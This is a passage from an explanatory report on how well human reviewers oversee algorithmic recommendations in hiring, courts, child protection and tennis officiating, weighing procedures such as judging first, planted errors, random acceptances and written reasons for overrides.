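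Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, compared two review procedures with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI's assessment fitted the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict. The other group gave their own verdict first.

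In the third case, where the assessment was wrong, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing it gave the right answer, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen it. Once the first group had seen the assessment too, only 43 per cent of them did so, compared with 34 per cent of the other group at that step. That difference could be due to chance.

Few people adopted the AI's answer. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 finally agreed with it and 32 settled on "medium", which suggests that many were compromising between their own answer and the AI's. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, produced similar results. Judging first improved people's initial verdicts when the AI was wrong, but not their final ones.

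An employer would therefore have to use the first verdict in some way. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, with the AI as a second opinion and a third party to settle disagreements. If the manager's and the software's verdicts differed on a quarter of 2,000 applications a month, the third party would have to settle 500 cases a month.

Other experiments have had better results. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested. They were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* bases the conclusion in its title on a randomised experiment with trainee teachers.

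One variation shows the advice only when it contradicts the person's answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who received advice this way kept a correct answer 84 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong, and kept a wrong answer 41 per cent of the time when the advice was correct. By the formula used for the warehouse manager, their discernment was about 1.2, compared with 0.4 in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. Part of the difference probably comes from the task, since a person can look at the two faces again. Overall performance was not significantly better than when people saw the advice every time.

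Judging first also takes longer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of medical diagnosis, clinicians asked to judge before seeing the AI's opinion spent 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 for those who saw it first. The difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds, or about 15 per cent, and became significant when the analysis left out six participants who hadn't followed the instructions. All six had been asked to judge first, so an employer might have trouble getting busy staff to do it. If judging first added 15 per cent to the manager's three minutes per application, she would need another 15 hours a month.

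People may also become attached to their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer to a reasoning puzzle. The more confident participants were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, even after accounting for whether the participant or the AI was right. Only 27 people took part, and the analysis was exploratory.

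Recording a first answer also creates evidence of every later change of mind. Almog chose this design in *Barriers to AI Adoption* partly because it showed the freelancers that he was reliably tracking how often they adopted the AI's recommendations. A manager who thinks her boss admires independence could become more stubborn under this procedure. The firm could reduce that risk by hiding first answers from whoever decides on promotions.

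These experiments don't involve real selection decisions. The closest evidence from a working institution comes from the Colombian bank trial, where credit committees worked harder when they expected to see a score later.

### Permission to adjust the result

People who can change an algorithm's output should be able to correct its mistakes, and may be more willing to use it. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested both ideas with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students.

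Participants predicted how American high school students had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. They chose between estimates from a statistical model and estimates from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could change it. One prediction, picked at random, earned up to 15 Swiss francs depending on its accuracy.

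Sixty-six per cent of people who couldn't change the model's estimates chose to use the model. The option to adjust the estimates raised that share by 7 percentage points and made people more confident in their predictions. It also made the predictions slightly worse, increasing the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

Participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates, so they weren't simply accepting them. But they changed only 60 per cent of the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64 per cent of the rest. When they did change the least accurate estimates, they also made smaller changes than they made to the others.

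The participants had little chance of doing better, because they saw the same nine facts as the model. If a student did far better than those facts suggested, the model's prediction would be far off, and nothing on the screen would show it. The Allegheny screeners, by contrast, could see in the records that a score had left something out.

The experiment is therefore a good guide to a reviewer who has only the information the software has, such as a recruiter who reads an AI's summary and never opens the transcript. It is a weaker guide to a manager who has interviewed the applicant. Before letting somebody adjust a score, an employer should be able to name the information that person will have that the software won't.

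Sele and Chugunova cite a finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can make even small corrections. A cap on the size of corrections might keep that benefit while limiting the harm from needless changes, but it would stop a reviewer from fixing a large error.

### Planted cases

None of the trials described earlier, in universities, firms, banks and courts, used Yin and colleagues' method of planting errors to keep reviewers checking.

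The warehouse firm could plant a mistaken "reject" by taking the application of a supervisor who has done well, changing the identifying details and showing it to the manager with that recommendation. It would need the supervisor's consent, and would have to pick somebody the manager didn't know. If planted files made up 5 per cent of 2,000 applications, the manager would spend five hours of her month on them.

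The firm would also have to plant sound recommendations, because a manager who objects to everything catches every planted error. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) illustrates the problem with automatic checks that withhold doubtful answers from software that answers questions by querying a database. The researchers planted 480 errors in correct answers. The checks caught every planted error of four kinds, and 70 to 90 per cent of the others. However, they also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the same answers without the errors.

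The checks withheld only 44 per cent of the wrong answers that the software had produced itself. Planted errors were easier to catch than real ones, and the same could easily be true in hiring. A successful supervisor's old application was good enough to get him hired, so it probably looks better than the applications of suitable people the firm turns away. If the manager caught nine out of ten planted errors, the firm might expect her to miss two of the software's next 20 mistakes, but she would miss about 11 if she caught real mistakes at the same rate as those checks.

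Planted cases are therefore better for comparing the same manager in quiet and busy weeks than for estimating how many real mistakes she misses.

### Accepting some refused applicants at random

A firm can learn how refused applicants would have done by hiring a random sample of them. It can then see what share of refusals were wrong and hold the manager responsible for those mistakes.

Let *p* be the share of refused applicants who would have done well and *m* the margin of error the firm will tolerate. For 95 per cent confidence, it needs roughly

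*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

random acceptances. Suppose that *p* is 0.3 and that, as before, a bad hire and a missed good hire each cost the firm $20,000. Each random acceptance then costs the firm $8,000 on average, because it has a 70 per cent chance of losing $20,000 and a 30 per cent chance of saving it.

| Random acceptances | Likely range for the estimate | Net cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
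| 20 | 10% to 50% | $160,000 |
| 81 | 20% to 40% | $648,000 |
| 323 | 25% to 35% | $2.6 million |

Few firms would pay that much for an estimate, but sampling only borderline applicants is far cheaper. The manager who wants to be 80 per cent sure refuses people with a 70 per cent chance of doing well. If the firm hires 81 of them at random, it gets the same 10-point margin of error and should gain about $648,000 instead of losing money. It learns nothing about the applicants she was most certain to refuse, but those refusals are less likely to be wrong.

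The firm would have to treat these people like other new supervisors, and ideally nobody at the branch would know how they were chosen. It would also have to wait a year for the results and leave the failures off the manager's record.

Using the results to reward or punish her is harder. If the firm samples 81 of every 1,000 refusals, it finds about one wrong refusal in 12. To deter wrong refusals as strongly as bad hires, it would have to punish each wrong refusal it finds about 12 times as severely as a bad hire. Her career would then depend on which files the firm happened to draw. Judging her on her overall rate of wrong refusals over a few years would be fairer.

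Accepting someone who turns out to be unsuitable may also harm people other than the employer, such as the staff that person supervises. Releasing bail defendants at random would keep some harmless people out of jail but expose strangers to the risk of violence. A child-protection office could hardly close high-risk reports at random.

An institution that assigns cases to reviewers at random can learn something without accepting more cases, by comparing strict and lenient reviewers as Angelova and colleagues did.

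### Being overruled by a machine

In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied how professional tennis officials' own calls changed once a machine could overrule them. They used camera data, which show where the ball landed regardless of the official's call.

From 2006, players at many tennis tournaments could challenge a call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. The stadium screen showed the result, so everyone saw when an official was wrong. Almog and colleagues compared officials' first calls in 109 men's matches without challenges and 589 with them. Hawk-Eye was already recording where the ball landed in the earlier matches, before challenges were allowed.

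Officials became more likely to call close balls "in". For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

The likely reason is that a mistaken "out" call is more awkward to correct than a mistaken "in" call. When Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the point is over and the result is clear. When it reverses an "out" call, the official has already stopped play, and the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it. Officials seem to have avoided mistaken "out" calls because these could start an argument. Within matches, they also shifted their calls to avoid repeating a mistake after Hawk-Eye reversed it, and the shift was larger after a mistaken "out".

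Neither change is precisely estimated, and tournaments did not adopt the system at random. The contrast between calls just outside and just inside the line is statistically significant in the full data, but not in the subset of tournaments observed both with and without challenges.

Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials became careless because a machine would catch their mistakes. Within 100 millimetres of the line, officials' first calls were wrong about 1 percentage point less often with review, a difference that could be due to chance. When corrections are included, mistakes fell from 13.9 to 9.0 per 100 close calls.

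Players often failed to challenge bad calls. Review corrected only 34 per cent of mistaken "in" calls and 22 per cent of mistaken "out" calls in that range. The same happened in baseball, which introduced challenges to ball and strike calls in 2026. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) examines 8,447 challenges and reports that players did not challenge many calls that the system would have overturned. Umpires' calls also came to depend less on a player's status. Rejected applicants see much less of the decision than batters do, so a review that depends on their complaints would probably miss even more mistakes.

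The tennis results suggest that a firm should consider what happens after an audit corrects a hiring decision. If the audit can overturn the manager's decisions before she sends any letters, reversing a "hire" is as easy as reversing a "reject". If the audit comes a week later, reversing a rejection means an apologetic phone call, while reversing a hire means withdrawing an offer from somebody who may have resigned from another job. The manager might start rejecting more people to avoid withdrawing offers, even if the audit treated both mistakes alike.

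However, Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply mainly where the reviewing system is highly accurate, and hiring has no equivalent of Hawk-Eye. A manager overruled by software that is right 75 per cent of the time could reasonably argue that the software was wrong.

### Written reasons

An employer that wants to learn from overrides may ask managers to explain each one. This makes disagreeing with the algorithm more work than agreeing, as the Allegheny hotline workers found.

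The threshold rule shows the effect. Suppose the manager regards a bad hire and a missed good one as equally bad, so that her threshold is 0.5. Writing an explanation is a nuisance worth a fifth of either mistake. To hire against a "reject", she now needs *p* to satisfy

(1 − *p*) + 0.2 < *p*,

which means a chance above 0.6. By the same reasoning, she refuses against a "hire" only if the chance is below 0.4. For everybody in between, she does what the software recommends. If she had to write a reason for every decision, the 0.2 would appear on both sides and cancel out, and her threshold would return to 0.5.

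Writing reasons for all 2,000 decisions, at two minutes each, would take the manager 67 hours a month. She would soon have a few stock sentences, and the easiest would be "I agree with the recommendation". The firm could rule that sentence out by requiring her to cite something in the file, which would be a form of process accountability. If the firm instead asked for reasons in a random 5 per cent of all cases, chosen after she had decided but while she still remembered the file, the writing would take her just over three hours a month.

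This is only a prediction from the threshold rule. Evidence from working institutions is harder to interpret, because rules about overrides usually come with other pressures. In Catalonia, prison officials use a system called RisCanvi to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. According to Agudo and colleagues, an official who changes its assessment needs a second person to validate the change, and officials disagree with the system only 3.2 per cent of the time. They also note that only 18 per cent of the inmates it rated high-risk reoffended.

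An 18 per cent risk may still be well above average, so the second figure doesn't prove that officials should have overridden most high ratings. Validation may have discouraged them from making changes, which would explain the first figure, but they may instead have been short of time, or have trusted the system because nobody told them its record. A prison service could test whether validation discourages changes by requiring it for a random sample of all assessments in some prisons, and only for changed assessments in others.

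### Evidence before adoption

All these procedures rest on the assumption that an institution should use the algorithm and only needs to improve the review. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, questions that assumption. He surveyed 41 policies and argues that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring it can then do harm, he argues, because a faulty tool looks acceptable when a human makes the final decision, and agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the damage it does.

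Green, who co-authored the experiments on risk scores, also points to reviewers' working conditions, saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

He proposes a two-stage test for government agencies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide empirical evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it won approval.

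Sele and Chugunova's experiment supports part of his argument. The option to adjust made people more willing to use the model but did not make the results more accurate. Most participants still thought that a human should almost always monitor algorithms that make important decisions.

But people may want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents chose between descriptions of hiring processes. They were 29 percentage points more likely to choose a process in which a human decided after seeing an AI's suggestions than one in which the AI decided alone. A right of appeal, an opt-out and a bias audit each had a smaller effect. These three remained about as attractive when the AI made more mistakes, which suggests that respondents valued them for more than catching errors. The experiment could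 not establish the same for human involvement.

The results also give some support to Green's worry about false reassurance. When the AI screened applicants first and a human decided afterwards, the process gained 26 points, almost as much as when the AI only made suggestions. But the human may then never see the applicants the AI screened out. An employer could therefore get most of the credit for involving a human while the software makes most of the rejections.

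There is also evidence against Green's view that people can't oversee algorithms effectively. The Allegheny screeners were less likely to follow faulty scores, and the child-protection teams in *Better Together?* seem to have combined the score with their own knowledge. His proposal allows for such cases, because agencies with evidence like this could present it and the burden would fall on those that have none.

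The second stage may protect people less than the first. When the Dutch tax authority began scoring benefit applications, politicians were demanding tougher action against fraud, and voters might well have approved the model. Private employers have no equivalent public to ask, though a regulator or works council could review their evidence.

An agency can't fully test how its staff will use a tool until they start using it. It could begin with a randomised pilot, as Dane County did, and make wider use depend on the results. Even a good pilot might not predict how staff will use the tool later, because reviewers may come to disagree with it less over time, as the Allegheny workers believed they had. The agency would therefore need to repeat the test for as long as it used the tool.
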